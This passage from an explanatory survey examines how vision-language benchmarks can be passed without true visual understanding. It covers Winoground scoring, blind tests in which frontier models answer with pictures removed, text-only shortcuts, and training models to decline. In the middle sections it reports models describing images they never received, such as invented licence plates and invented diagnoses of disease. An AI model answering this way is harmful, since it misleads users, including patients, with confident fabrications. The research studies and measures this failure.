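- The text score is 1 if the model prefers the right caption for each picture: s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁).
- The image score is 1 if it prefers the right picture for each caption: s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀).
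- The group score is 1 if the text score and the image score are both 1.

A model that assigns its four scores at random has a 1/2 chance of satisfying each inequality. The two inequalities in the text score involve different numbers, so they are independent and the chance level is 1/4. The same goes for the image score. The group score requires both correct combinations to score higher than both incorrect ones. There are six ways to choose which two of the four numbers are the highest, and only one of them is right, so the chance level is 1/6, or 16.7%. This is higher than 1/4 times 1/4 because the text and image scores use the same four numbers and so are not independent.

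People recruited online reached a group score of 85.5%. None of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested reached the 16.7% expected from random guessing. The best, VinVL, got 14.5%, and CLIP got 8%.

A score below chance does not mean that a model has less information than a random guesser. Suppose its scores are simply the sum of a number for the caption and a number for the picture:

s(C, I) = a(C) + b(I)

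This model prefers the same caption for both pictures and the same picture for both captions, so it scores zero on all three measures. Such a strong preference can hide some correct information about which caption fits which picture. Thrush and colleagues saw signs of such preferences when both photographs came from the same photo shoot. On these pairs, most models had a group score of 0%, which suggested that they chose one picture regardless of the caption.

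*Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) found that, besides sensitivity to word order, some items require common sense or spotting details that are hard to see. People also get a few items wrong. For example, all ten workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both of its pictures, including one in which the child looks at someone *through* the glass.

### One picture and two captions

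With 400 items, Winoground is too small for detailed comparisons between kinds of swap. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO (attribution, relation and order), a benchmark of more than 50,000 items. In most items, the model must choose between two captions for one picture, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", so chance level is 50%. In another part, the model must pick the original caption from a set of five that includes four scrambled versions, so chance level is 20%.

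The tested models score how well a caption fits a picture. CLIP does only this and produces no text, but researchers still call it a vision-language model, and many models that do produce text use its image encoder. On items that swap adjectives between two objects, CLIP got 62% right and BLIP got 88%. Relations between objects were harder. BLIP averaged 66% on spatial relations and 56% on verbs, and it gave the caption about the grass eating the horse a probability of 81%.

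Yuksekgonul and colleagues traced the problem to training. CLIP learns to pick out a picture's caption from a batch of others. If the other captions are about boats and birthday cakes, the words "horse" and "grass" are enough to find the right one, whatever their order. To check this, the researchers scrambled the captions in standard tests of picture search, or cut the pictures into nine pieces and rearranged them. Most models lost little accuracy. Ignoring word order is thus a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense. Yuksekgonul's team proposed adding scrambled captions to each training batch as wrong answers, and models trained this way did much better on ARO.

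However, a program can reject a false caption in ARO without seeing the picture if the caption is implausible, such as one that says the grass is eating the horse. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, tested two text-only programs on ARO and similar benchmarks. One rates how plausible a sentence is, and the other checks its grammar. These programs outperformed the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten tasks.

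Their own benchmark, also called SugarCrepe, has 7,512 items with more sensible false captions. For a photograph captioned "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant", the older method of swapping words produced a caption in which a fence stands behind a woman. ChatGPT, which wrote the false captions for SugarCrepe, produced one in which the elephant is behind the fence, looking at the woman. Hsieh and colleagues checked the captions against the pictures by hand and removed any that were accidentally true.

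They then dealt with the remaining bias by discarding items. For each item and each text-only program M, they computed the gap

g = M(true caption) − M(false caption)

The two gaps give every item a position on a grid. Hsieh and colleagues removed items at random until each cell held as many items as the cell opposite it across the origin. Among the remaining items, the true caption is the more plausible one about half the time and the more grammatical one about half the time. Both text-only programs scored about 50% on the finished benchmark.

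Much of the gain from training against swapped captions then disappeared. On swapped captions made by the older method, this training raised a CLIP model's accuracy to 94.48%, compared with 68.81% after ordinary training. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, the model scored 76.21% with this training and 70.83% with ordinary training, while people scored 99.5%. The model had apparently learned to spot odd captions, but only a little about which object was doing what.

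SugarCrepe removes only the two cues that its developers measured. People wrote the true captions and ChatGPT wrote the false ones, so a program that can distinguish their styles might still do well. Winoground avoids this problem because each caption is true of one picture and false of the other. The table gives the expected percentages for three simple programs, assuming yes/no questions for the balanced pairs and captions that contain the same words.

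| Program | One question, two pictures: by item | One question, two pictures: by pair | One picture, two captions | Two pictures, two captions: group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50 | 25 | 50 | 16.7 |
| Ignores the picture | at most 50 | 0 | up to 100 | 0 |
| Ignores word order | up to 100 | up to 100 | 50 | 0 |

### Scores in 2025 and the dispute over the group score

Vision-language models that produce text now score far higher than the models tested in 2022. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, report a Winoground group score of 69.75% for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in April 2025. They obtained s(C, I) from the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the caption describes. GPT-5 did not provide such probabilities at the time, so they could not test it in the same way. Models that only match captions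 to pictures have improved little. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports a group score of 13.25%, still below chance, for SigLIP 2-Giant, a newer model of the same type as CLIP.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score understates what all these models can do. They propose a matching score that compares only the two possible ways of pairing everything up. An item counts as correct if

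s(C₀, I₀) + s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁) + s(C₁, I₀)

Suppose a model produces these scores:

| | Picture I₀ | Picture I₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Caption C₀ | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Caption C₁ | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The model scores the right caption higher for each picture, but it scores I₁ higher with either caption, so it fails the image score and the group score. It passes the matching score because 0.6 + 0.9 is more than 0.8 + 0.5. Any general bias toward one picture or caption adds the same amount to both sides of this inequality and cancels out.

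Under this measure GPT-4.1 rises to 91.38%, and a small matching model called SigLIP-B16 rises from 10.25% to 67%. But there are only two ways to pair the items, so chance level also rises, from 1/6 to 1/2. One way to allow for this is to measure how much of the distance from chance to a perfect score each model covers. GPT-4.1 then rises from 64% to 83% of that distance, and SigLIP-B16 from slightly below chance to about a third of it. So the preferences were hiding real information, though SigLIP-B16 has much less of it than the rise to 67% suggests.

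Zhu and colleagues describe the 91.38% as the first result above human performance. But the human figure of 85.5% comes from the stricter group score. Any answer that passes the group score also passes the matching score, so people would score at least 85.5% on it. The workers also judged one picture and one caption at a time, and Thrush and colleagues expected much higher human scores if people could compare both pictures and both captions at once.

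In response to the objection that the matching score is an easier test, Zhu and colleagues point out that a model can be trained on the pairing it chose, and will then pass the original group score whenever that pairing was right. They also train models repeatedly on their most confident pairings, without telling them the correct ones, which brings SigLIP-B16 to 72.5%. This approach relies on knowing in advance that each caption belongs to exactly one picture. Someone who uploads a single photograph and asks whether it shows a lightbulb surrounded by plants doesn't give the model that information. The group score is closer to that situation, but the matching score is better at detecting whether the model has any information about the relation.

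### What a correct pair leaves open

A model that recombined words regardless of the picture would score zero, so GPT-4.1's 69.75% is hard to explain that way unless the model has memorised the items. Pairing does not protect against contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. Winoground has been public since 2022, and a model trained on its items could recall which caption came with which photograph.

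Pairing also doesn't show which part of the picture the model used. The two items in a minimal pair differ only in the detail that changes the correct answer, but stock photographs differ in many ways at once. If one picture shows a skier and the other a tennis player, a model can name both sports from the snow and the court while ignoring what the people are doing.

A model may also succeed with one wording and fail with another. *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* (Khemlani, Tran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with TableTest, a set of computer-generated pictures of objects on a table. The study used all 4,032 pictures with two objects side by side and questioned three small open models on the same simple facts about left and right in eight ways. All three models could name at least 96% of the objects when shown them one at a time.

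Khemlani and colleagues conclude that logically equivalent descriptions can degrade performance, but switching between strictly equivalent descriptions made only a modest difference. For example, "the blender is to the right of the cupcake" means the same as "the cupcake is to the left of the blender". In true-or-false questions, the models averaged 79% on statements with "left" and 75% on those with "right". Whether the statement was true made a larger difference, as the models got 88% of true statements right and 66% of false ones. The weakest model, InstructBLIP, was right on 73% of true statements and 23% of false ones, which is close to what a program would score by answering "true" three times out of four regardless of the picture.

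The largest differences came from changes in the task. When Llama 3.2 had to choose a correct description from four options, two of which were correct, it succeeded 86% of the time. When it had to choose an incorrect one, it scored 44%, below the 50% expected from random choice. It scored 85% when a written description replaced the picture, so it could follow the instruction. In a benchmark that used only the first format, the model would have appeared to understand left and right fairly well.

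These models had 7 to 11 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones. Claude 4.6, a stronger model, still had some trouble with left and right. *SpatialChain* (2026) reports that the model got 76% of "left of" questions and 83% of "right of" questions correct, compared with 93% for "in front of". The paper attributes this to typical word combinations, which make "in front of" easier to guess, whereas left and right have to come from the picture. However, the "left" and "right" questions were not paired, so the gap between them may reflect harder pictures rather than the wording. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

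*Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) combines the two kinds of pairing. It reverses the question, from "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" to "Is the plate to the left of the cup?", and separately swaps the objects' positions in the picture. Either change flips the correct answer. A program that ignores the picture gives the same answer after the objects are swapped, and one that ignores word order gives the same answer to the reversed question.

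## Frontier models tested with the pictures removed

In a blind test, the experimenter removes the pictures, so the test needs no paired photographs. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gave this test to frontier models, the most capable available at the time. The models kept most of their accuracy and often described the missing pictures in detail.

### Descriptions of absent pictures

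To measure how often models describe pictures they don't have, Asadi and colleagues put together Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions, with ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds, handwriting and circuit diagrams. A typical question asks for the number on a licence plate, but the model receives only the question, with no warning that a picture is missing. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned the missing picture or showed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of responses that did neither. Even an empty reply counts as a mirage under this rule, though the examples in the paper clearly describe missing pictures.

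The rate averaged more than 60% for models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. With no picture provided, Gemini 3 Pro reported that a Texas licence plate read BYR 3342 and that a crowd contained 98 people. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models had mirage rates between 90% and 100%. Models reported the missing picture more often in consumer apps than through the programming interface, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that difference. Such prompts imply that a picture is attached, so a model that answers as if it had one is partly accepting a false premise. The failure still matters in practice, because software that loses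 a user's upload may send the model much the same message.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, with a prompt that falsely mentioned an attached image. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and non-answers combined, and they often included urgent conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma. Models invented diagnoses much less often in a Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) study. When a medical image was missing, they declined to answer about 82% of the time and invented a diagnosis the other 18%, according to the CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*. The two studies used different prompts, so neither result is a fixed property of vision-language models.

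### Six benchmarks without their pictures

Asadi and colleagues ran the blind test on GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, using six benchmarks. Three are general: MMMU-Pro, which has college-level questions in 30 subjects, and the video benchmarks Video-MME and Video-MMMU. The other three are VQA-RAD (radiology), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy). The prompts were the same with and without the pictures. They included the benchmark's name, an instruction to use the image and, for multiple-choice questions, a requirement to answer, so the models had little room to decline.

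Asadi and colleagues define the mirage score as accuracy without the pictures divided by accuracy with them. It averaged 70–80% for each model and ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with medical benchmarks near the top of that range. They report that for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without the pictures was greater than the gain from adding them.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds because it doesn't account for guessing. VQA-RAD has yes/no questions, so a model that guesses at random without the pictures gets about 50%, and the pictures can add at most another 50 points. Even a model with perfect vision could not gain more from the pictures than it scores without them, unless it scored below chance without them.

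A simple correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If it knows a fraction k of the answers and chance level is c, its accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)c

Solving for k gives (a − c)/(1 − c). If b is the accuracy without pictures, the share of this knowledge that survives their removal is

(b − c)/(a − c)

GPT-5.1 answered 829 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions correctly without the pictures, or 47.9%, and scored 76.0% with them. Its mirage score, the ratio of the two, is 63%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing among four options from both scores gives a corrected share of 22.9/51.0, or 45%. The table applies this correction, which is not in the paper, to the nine cases for which Asadi and colleagues give exact counts, assuming four options for MMMU-Pro and five for the others.

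| Benchmark | Model | Without pictures | With pictures | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
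| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

The average falls from 63% to 47%. The counts also contradict the claim about every model and benchmark, since Gemini 3 Pro's visual gain exceeds its blind accuracy on both MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. The counts come from a later experiment in the same paper, which may have used separate runs.

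Sources differ on the number of answer options in MMMU-Pro. Asadi and colleagues describe a four-option test, but *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) lists a four-option and a ten-option version with 1,730 questions each. According to *MMMU-Pro* (2024), the official score averages the ten-option version and one that puts the whole question in a screenshot. The table's three scores with pictures match those Google DeepMind published for the same models, and Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* (2026) uses the official average. The blind scores may therefore come from an easier format than the scores with pictures.

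If the blind test actually used ten options, chance was 12.8% and GPT-5.1's corrected share rises to 56%. If only the scores with pictures came from the harder formats, the share is below 45%. For example, it would be 36% if GPT-5.1 could score 88.6% with pictures on the four-option version. The leading models tested by Vals AI scored slightly higher than that.

Even the lower estimates are high for a benchmark whose developers had removed questions that text-only models could solve. But, as with the colour reader that answers "yellow" when blind, these estimates don't show that GPT-5.1 ignored the pictures when it was given them.

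### Telling the model that the picture is missing

Benchmark developers often look for questions that can be answered without the picture by telling a model to guess without seeing it. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving the picture out without telling the model. They gave GPT-5.1 the questions from MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA again, told it that the picture was missing and asked for its best guess with a reason.

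Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, silent omission gave the higher score in 23 subjects and guessing in 5, with 2 tied. If the instruction made no difference and the subjects were independent, silent omission would score higher in at least 23 of the 28 untied subjects only about once in 2,200 tries, so the effect is unlikely to be noise.

Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two different ways, reasoning cautiously from the text when told to guess, but also exploiting hidden patterns in the benchmark when prompted as if a picture were there. A simpler explanation could be that the added sentences contradict the rest of the prompt, which still tells the model to answer from the picture, or that they ask for written reasons. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify the internal mechanism, which *Mirage Probes* (2026) investigates with small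 classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Whatever the cause, a developer who screens questions by telling a model to guess will probably miss some that models can answer without the picture.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions and answers, without the X-rays. On the held-out test questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote plausible explanations that described X-rays it had never received. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test questions.

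The questions and options in ReXVQA must therefore contain regularities that predict the answers. We can learn much less from the result about radiologists, who had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's answers. The result also doesn't show that the frontier models relied on these regularities when they had the X-rays.

However, models can use some of the clues without special training. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave 500 ReXVQA questions to five general-purpose models. The models averaged 61% without the X-rays and 74% with them. For benchmarks without a training set, researchers can look for such clues by training a text-only model on some of the test questions and testing it on the rest.

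### The B-Clean filter

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a filter for comparing models on existing benchmarks. They run every model without the pictures, delete each question that at least one model answers correctly, and compare the models on the remaining questions with the pictures restored. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the filter deleted about three quarters of each benchmark, leaving 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

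Guessing alone would account for much of this. Three independent random guessers all miss a four-option question with probability (3/4)³, or 0.42, so the filter would delete 58% of such questions even if the text contained no clues. With five options it would delete 49%.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the same rule on 4,751 questions with five models. For 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, at least one model answered correctly without the picture, below the 69.9% expected from five random guessers. Models sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing, which helps explain the shortfall. They conclude that such counts are of little use for judging multiple-choice questions. Open-ended questions are more informative because they have no chance level, and the rule flagged 17.5% of them.

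The filter also lowers the scores of models that take no clues from the text. Suppose a model reads some answers from the pictures and guesses the rest, and its guess for each question is the same with or without the picture. The filter deletes every question on which that guess would be right, so the model loses all its correct guesses and its score falls from a to (a − c)/(1 − c). The last column of the table gives this expected score, which is also not in the paper.

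| Benchmark | Model | Full benchmark | After B-Clean | Expected from lost lucky hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 72.8% | 74.7% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 41.1% | 56.9% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 39.1% | 57.4% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 52.3% | 72.3% |
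| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 15.4% | 51.9% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 22.1% | 54.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 61.0% |

On MMMU-Pro, the scores of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro fell about as much as would be expected from losing lucky guesses. Scores fell far more on the other two benchmarks, so something else contributed, possibly clues in the text or the difficulty of the remaining questions. Questions that three strong models miss without the picture may well be harder with it too, and questions with wrong answer keys are likely to survive the filter.

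GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA is 37 correct answers out of 240, while random choice among five options would give about 48. The filter alone can produce a score below chance, because it kept only questions that GPT-5.1 had answered wrongly without the images, and the model fails whenever it repeats that answer. The low score may partly reflect a tendency to rely on the text, but it isn't a fair measure of how well GPT-5.1 interprets microscope images.

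Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.0% on MMMU-Pro overall and 68.2% on the questions that remained after the deletions, which implies about 68% on the deleted ones. That is odd, because the model had answered 858 of the 1,302 deleted questions correctly without any pictures, so it should have scored much higher on them. A difference in format would explain this if the 68.0% came from the harder ten-option and screenshot versions.

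Asadi and colleagues emphasise that the filter changed the models' ranking on two benchmarks. But Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three, and the other two models swapped places by margins of about 5 questions on MMMU-Pro and 10 on MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues also caution that B-Clean scores depend on which models were used for filtering and should not be treated as absolute measures.

### From weak benchmarks to weak vision

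The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the study damning in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*. He took the chest X-ray result as a sign that something was deeply wrong with the models, and linked it to earlier work by Anh Totti Nguyen on their poor vision. He also concluded that jobs that need visual understanding, such as architect or civil engineer, were probably safe until researchers developed entirely new techniques, and that home robots that can't understand the visual world are only demos.

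Asadi and colleagues argue that current benchmarks often cannot distinguish visual understanding from skilled inference without pictures. They state explicitly that they are not claiming models never use images, or that every high benchmark score is invalid. A benchmark that fails to measure an ability provides no evidence that a model lacks it. Frontier models clearly get information from pictures in some tasks. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) reports scores between 93.7 and 98.1 for reading text in pictures, which a model could hardly achieve from the questions alone.

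Tests that models fail even with the pictures support Marcus's doubts better. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), people averaged 96.1% on 85 visual problems, while GPT-5.5, the best of six frontier models, solved 9. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 2 problems with the pictures removed, so the question text was very little help. Adding the pictures did not improve that score. These results cover one demanding set of tasks, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since.

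### Results on newer models

In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test on 28 models, including several released after the *Mirage* study. Their benchmark has 1,116 questions about experimental evidence such as spectra and microscope images. Although they had removed or revised questions answerable from the text alone, accuracy still averaged 21% without the pictures, compared with 36% with them. Every model did worse without the pictures. The table shows six of the models.

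| Model | With pictures | Without pictures | Visual gain (points) | Withheld an answer because the picture was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 23.5 | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 33.8 | 48.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 19.7 | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 24.2 | 51.2% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 25.3% | 21.5% | 3.8 | 1.0% |
| Intern-S1 Pro | 16.3% | 15.6% | 0.7 | 0.5% |

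The models that scored highest with pictures also gained much more from them than the weakest models did. Without the pictures, the spread in scores between models was only half as wide. If accuracy came mainly from clues in the text, the stronger models would have kept a similar lead.

Visual gains are harder to compare between individual models, because Han and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer. GPT-6 Astra refused to answer 48% of the questions. It got about 38% of the rest right, compared with 32% for Gemini 4 Argon, which almost never refused. GPT-6 Astra presumably answered the easier questions, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that it was better at inferring answers from text. But its larger visual gain may partly reflect how often it refused when the picture was missing.

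Across all 28 models, only 9.2% of the blind responses withheld an answer for this reason, and Claude Opus 5 never did so. The prompt discouraged this by asking for an answer, but the rate varied widely between models given the same questions, which suggests that developers can change this behaviour.

### Why training permits a model to ignore the picture

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the training objective. Let Q be a question, V its picture and A the correct answer. They compare the lowest average loss a model can reach if it uses the pictures with the lowest it can reach if it ignores them. The difference is

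H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H(A | Q), the entropy of the answer given the question, measures how uncertain the answer is to someone who knows only the question. H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains once they also see the picture. The difference is the conditional mutual information I(A; V | Q), which measures how much information the picture adds about the answer beyond the question. In the banana example, this is the saving in loss that shrank as yellow bananas became more common.

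Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the training loss cannot be used to tell whether a model uses pictures. This is true only when using them makes a negligible difference to the loss. Otherwise, the model with the lowest loss does use the pictures, though training may not find that model.

Ahmed and colleagues also argue that ordinary training data contain no cases where the picture is missing or wrong, so the loss doesn't constrain what a model does in those cases. They suppose that the model answers as if it had seen the kind of picture that usually accompanies such a question. This would explain why invented diagnoses lean towards disease, since people tend to collect and share medical images that show something noteworthy. The argument also implies that a model could use every picture it receives and still describe one that isn't there, so a high mirage rate is weak evidence that a model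 ignores pictures when it has them.

How much pictures improve accuracy depends heavily on the subject. Ahmed and colleagues gave questions from ten domains to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without the pictures. The pictures improved accuracy by anywhere from 1.2 percentage points on MedXpertQA-MM to 77.3 on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents.

The low end partly results from how the test was run. Ahmed and colleagues capped most responses at 128 tokens, which cut off long answers, and GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions asked without pictures. In Asadi and colleagues' test, which allowed long reasoning, GPT-5.1 gained about 22 points from the pictures on MedXpertQA-MM and Gemini 3 Pro gained 40. The high end is more reliable because a question about a document seldom reveals what the document contains.

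A picture can even lower a model's score. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), a language model fitted with a vision component scored 24.4 points higher with pictures than without them on spatial relations, but 14.1 points lower on relative reflectance, which concerns how much light surfaces reflect. The paper attributes the drop to the model reasoning about the picture and abandoning a good guess as a result. If so, the score fell because the model used the picture badly, not because it ignored it.

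### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues' remedy, called TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the component that connects the image encoder to the language model, so that a question matches its own picture better than four others. The theory behind this stage uses what they call the evidence advantage of a picture v for an answer a to question q:

log p(a | q, v) − log p(a | q, no picture)

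A model that ignores pictures gives every picture the same advantage, so it cannot identify the right one. Ahmed and colleagues prove that such a model is suboptimal when the training loss includes a contrast based on this advantage. In practice, training on this contrast barely changed the level of mirages. They instead used a simpler measure of similarity between question and picture, which the proof does not cover.

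The second stage shows the model each training question with the right picture, a blank one, a wrong one from the same domain and a wrong one from another domain. The model learns to answer in the first case and to decline in the other three. Experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, indicate that this stage does most of the work:

| Training examples | Mirage rate on blank and wrong pictures |
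|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% |
| Right pictures only | 96.4% |
| Right and blank pictures | 61.1% |
| Right pictures, plus refusals of unanswerable text questions | 77.3% |
| All four kinds of picture | 6.1% |

Training only on questions with the right pictures made mirages much more common, which fits the claim that ordinary training leaves this behaviour unsupervised. Training with blank pictures taught the model to decline only when the picture was blank. It still answered about 92% of the questions paired with the wrong picture.

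With both stages, the rate fell in all 15 training runs, which covered ten open models. It started between 45.0% and 88.2% and ended between 2.9% and 18.1%. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the automatic judge labeled more responses as mirages than human annotators did.

A model can recognise a blank picture with little understanding of what pictures show. A wrong picture from the same domain, such as another patient's X-ray, is a better test. On this test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate fell only from 37.5% to 24.4%, averaged over four training runs. Some of these cases are hard to judge, and two human annotators disagreed on 46 of the 140 they checked.

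Another approach leaves the model unchanged and screens its answers. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, used CLIP to check how well a question fits its picture, and withheld the answer if the fit was poor. This reduced mirage rates in 14 models from 57.3–75.0% to 7.5%. Ahmed and colleagues found that the best screens could match TIDE's low mirage rate on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but kept fewer correct answers, because a screen can only discard the model's answers.

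TIDE has a similar drawback, since a model that learns to decline questions sometimes does so when the picture is fine. In the four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid questions. In the run with the lowest mirage rate, InternVL3-8B declined 44.3% of valid questions, and its accuracy with the right pictures fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

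## Text-only models trained on a benchmark's own questions

A blind test can miss patterns that a model would learn by training on similar questions, as the text-only model trained on chest X-ray questions did. That model learned from public training questions, but most vision-language benchmarks contain only test questions. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore urged developers to train a text-only model on the test questions themselves before releasing a benchmark.

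### The Test-set Stress-Test

Training on test questions is normally cheating, because a model can memorise the answers. The Test-set Stress-Test gets around this by never scoring a model on a question it trained on:

1. Split the questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the parts.
3. Score the trained model on the fifth part.
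4. Start again with a fresh copy of the model and a different fifth part, until every question has a score.
5. Score the original model, without this training, on all the questions and compare.

The score for a multiple-choice question is the probability the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it is the share of ten tolerances, from 5% to 50%, that are larger than the answer's error. If a sofa is 200 cm long, a guess of 176 cm is 12% off, which is within eight of the ten tolerances, so the guess scores 0.8.

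Each question x gets a bias score s(x), which is its score in step 3. The benchmark's score is the average over all N questions, and the gain is the difference from the original model's average:

T = (1/N) Σ s(x)

gain = T − T₀

The table gives the results as percentages. GPT-4o's figures are ordinary accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so they are not directly comparable with the other columns.

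| Benchmark | Original Qwen2-7B | After training | Gain | GPT-4o without pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 | – |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

The two benchmarks with large gains generate most of their questions from templates. VSI-Bench asks about distances, sizes and numbers of objects in videos of indoor scenes, and CV-Bench asks similar questions about single pictures. An ordinary blind test would not have singled out VSI-Bench, because the original model scored 25.5% on its multiple-choice questions, which is close to chance and about the same as its score on MMStar.

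Small gains are less informative. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, the gain is −0.7 points when scored by probability but +5.4 when scored by the number of correct answers. A stronger text-only model might also find regularities that Qwen2-7B missed. The large gain on VSI-Bench is more reliable. Splitting the questions at random lets the model learn about a room from other questions about it, but when Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a scene together, the gain fell only to 17.0 points.

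### Knowledge and regularities

Comparing the trained model with the original helps separate two kinds of shortcut. A knowledge-based shortcut uses what a model learned in its earlier training, such as the usual height of a refrigerator. A statistical shortcut uses a regularity in the benchmark's questions and answers. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the pictures, yet training on other MMMU questions barely helped Qwen2-7B. Success on MMMU without the pictures therefore probably comes mostly from knowledge. Vision-language models with larger language components also score higher on MMMU without visual input, but not on VSI-Bench.

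One statistical shortcut is to answer "2" to every counting question in VSI-Bench. This is correct more than half the time, partly because the benchmark's developers left out objects that occur only once. According to *ReVSI* (2026), a program that always answers "2" scores 62%, since it also gets partial credit when the answer is 3. CV-Bench has another shortcut in its questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that mention one.

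Other cases fall between the two kinds. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, which is both a regularity of the test and a fact about dishwashers. *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model received such averages, taken from the test answers, in its prompt along with the videos. Its object-size score rose from 47% to 64%, close to the 69% of a model trained specially for spatial tasks. Under the stress test, this would count as a gain from regularities, although a model with better general knowledge would not have needed the averages.

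Models can learn a benchmark's regularities without seeing any of its test questions. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a vision-language model, on 10,000 questions generated in the same way as VSI-Bench's but from other scenes. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7% to 57.1% with the videos, and from 25.9% to 44.7% without them. The advantage from seeing the videos grew by less than two points, so the higher score is weak evidence of better vision.

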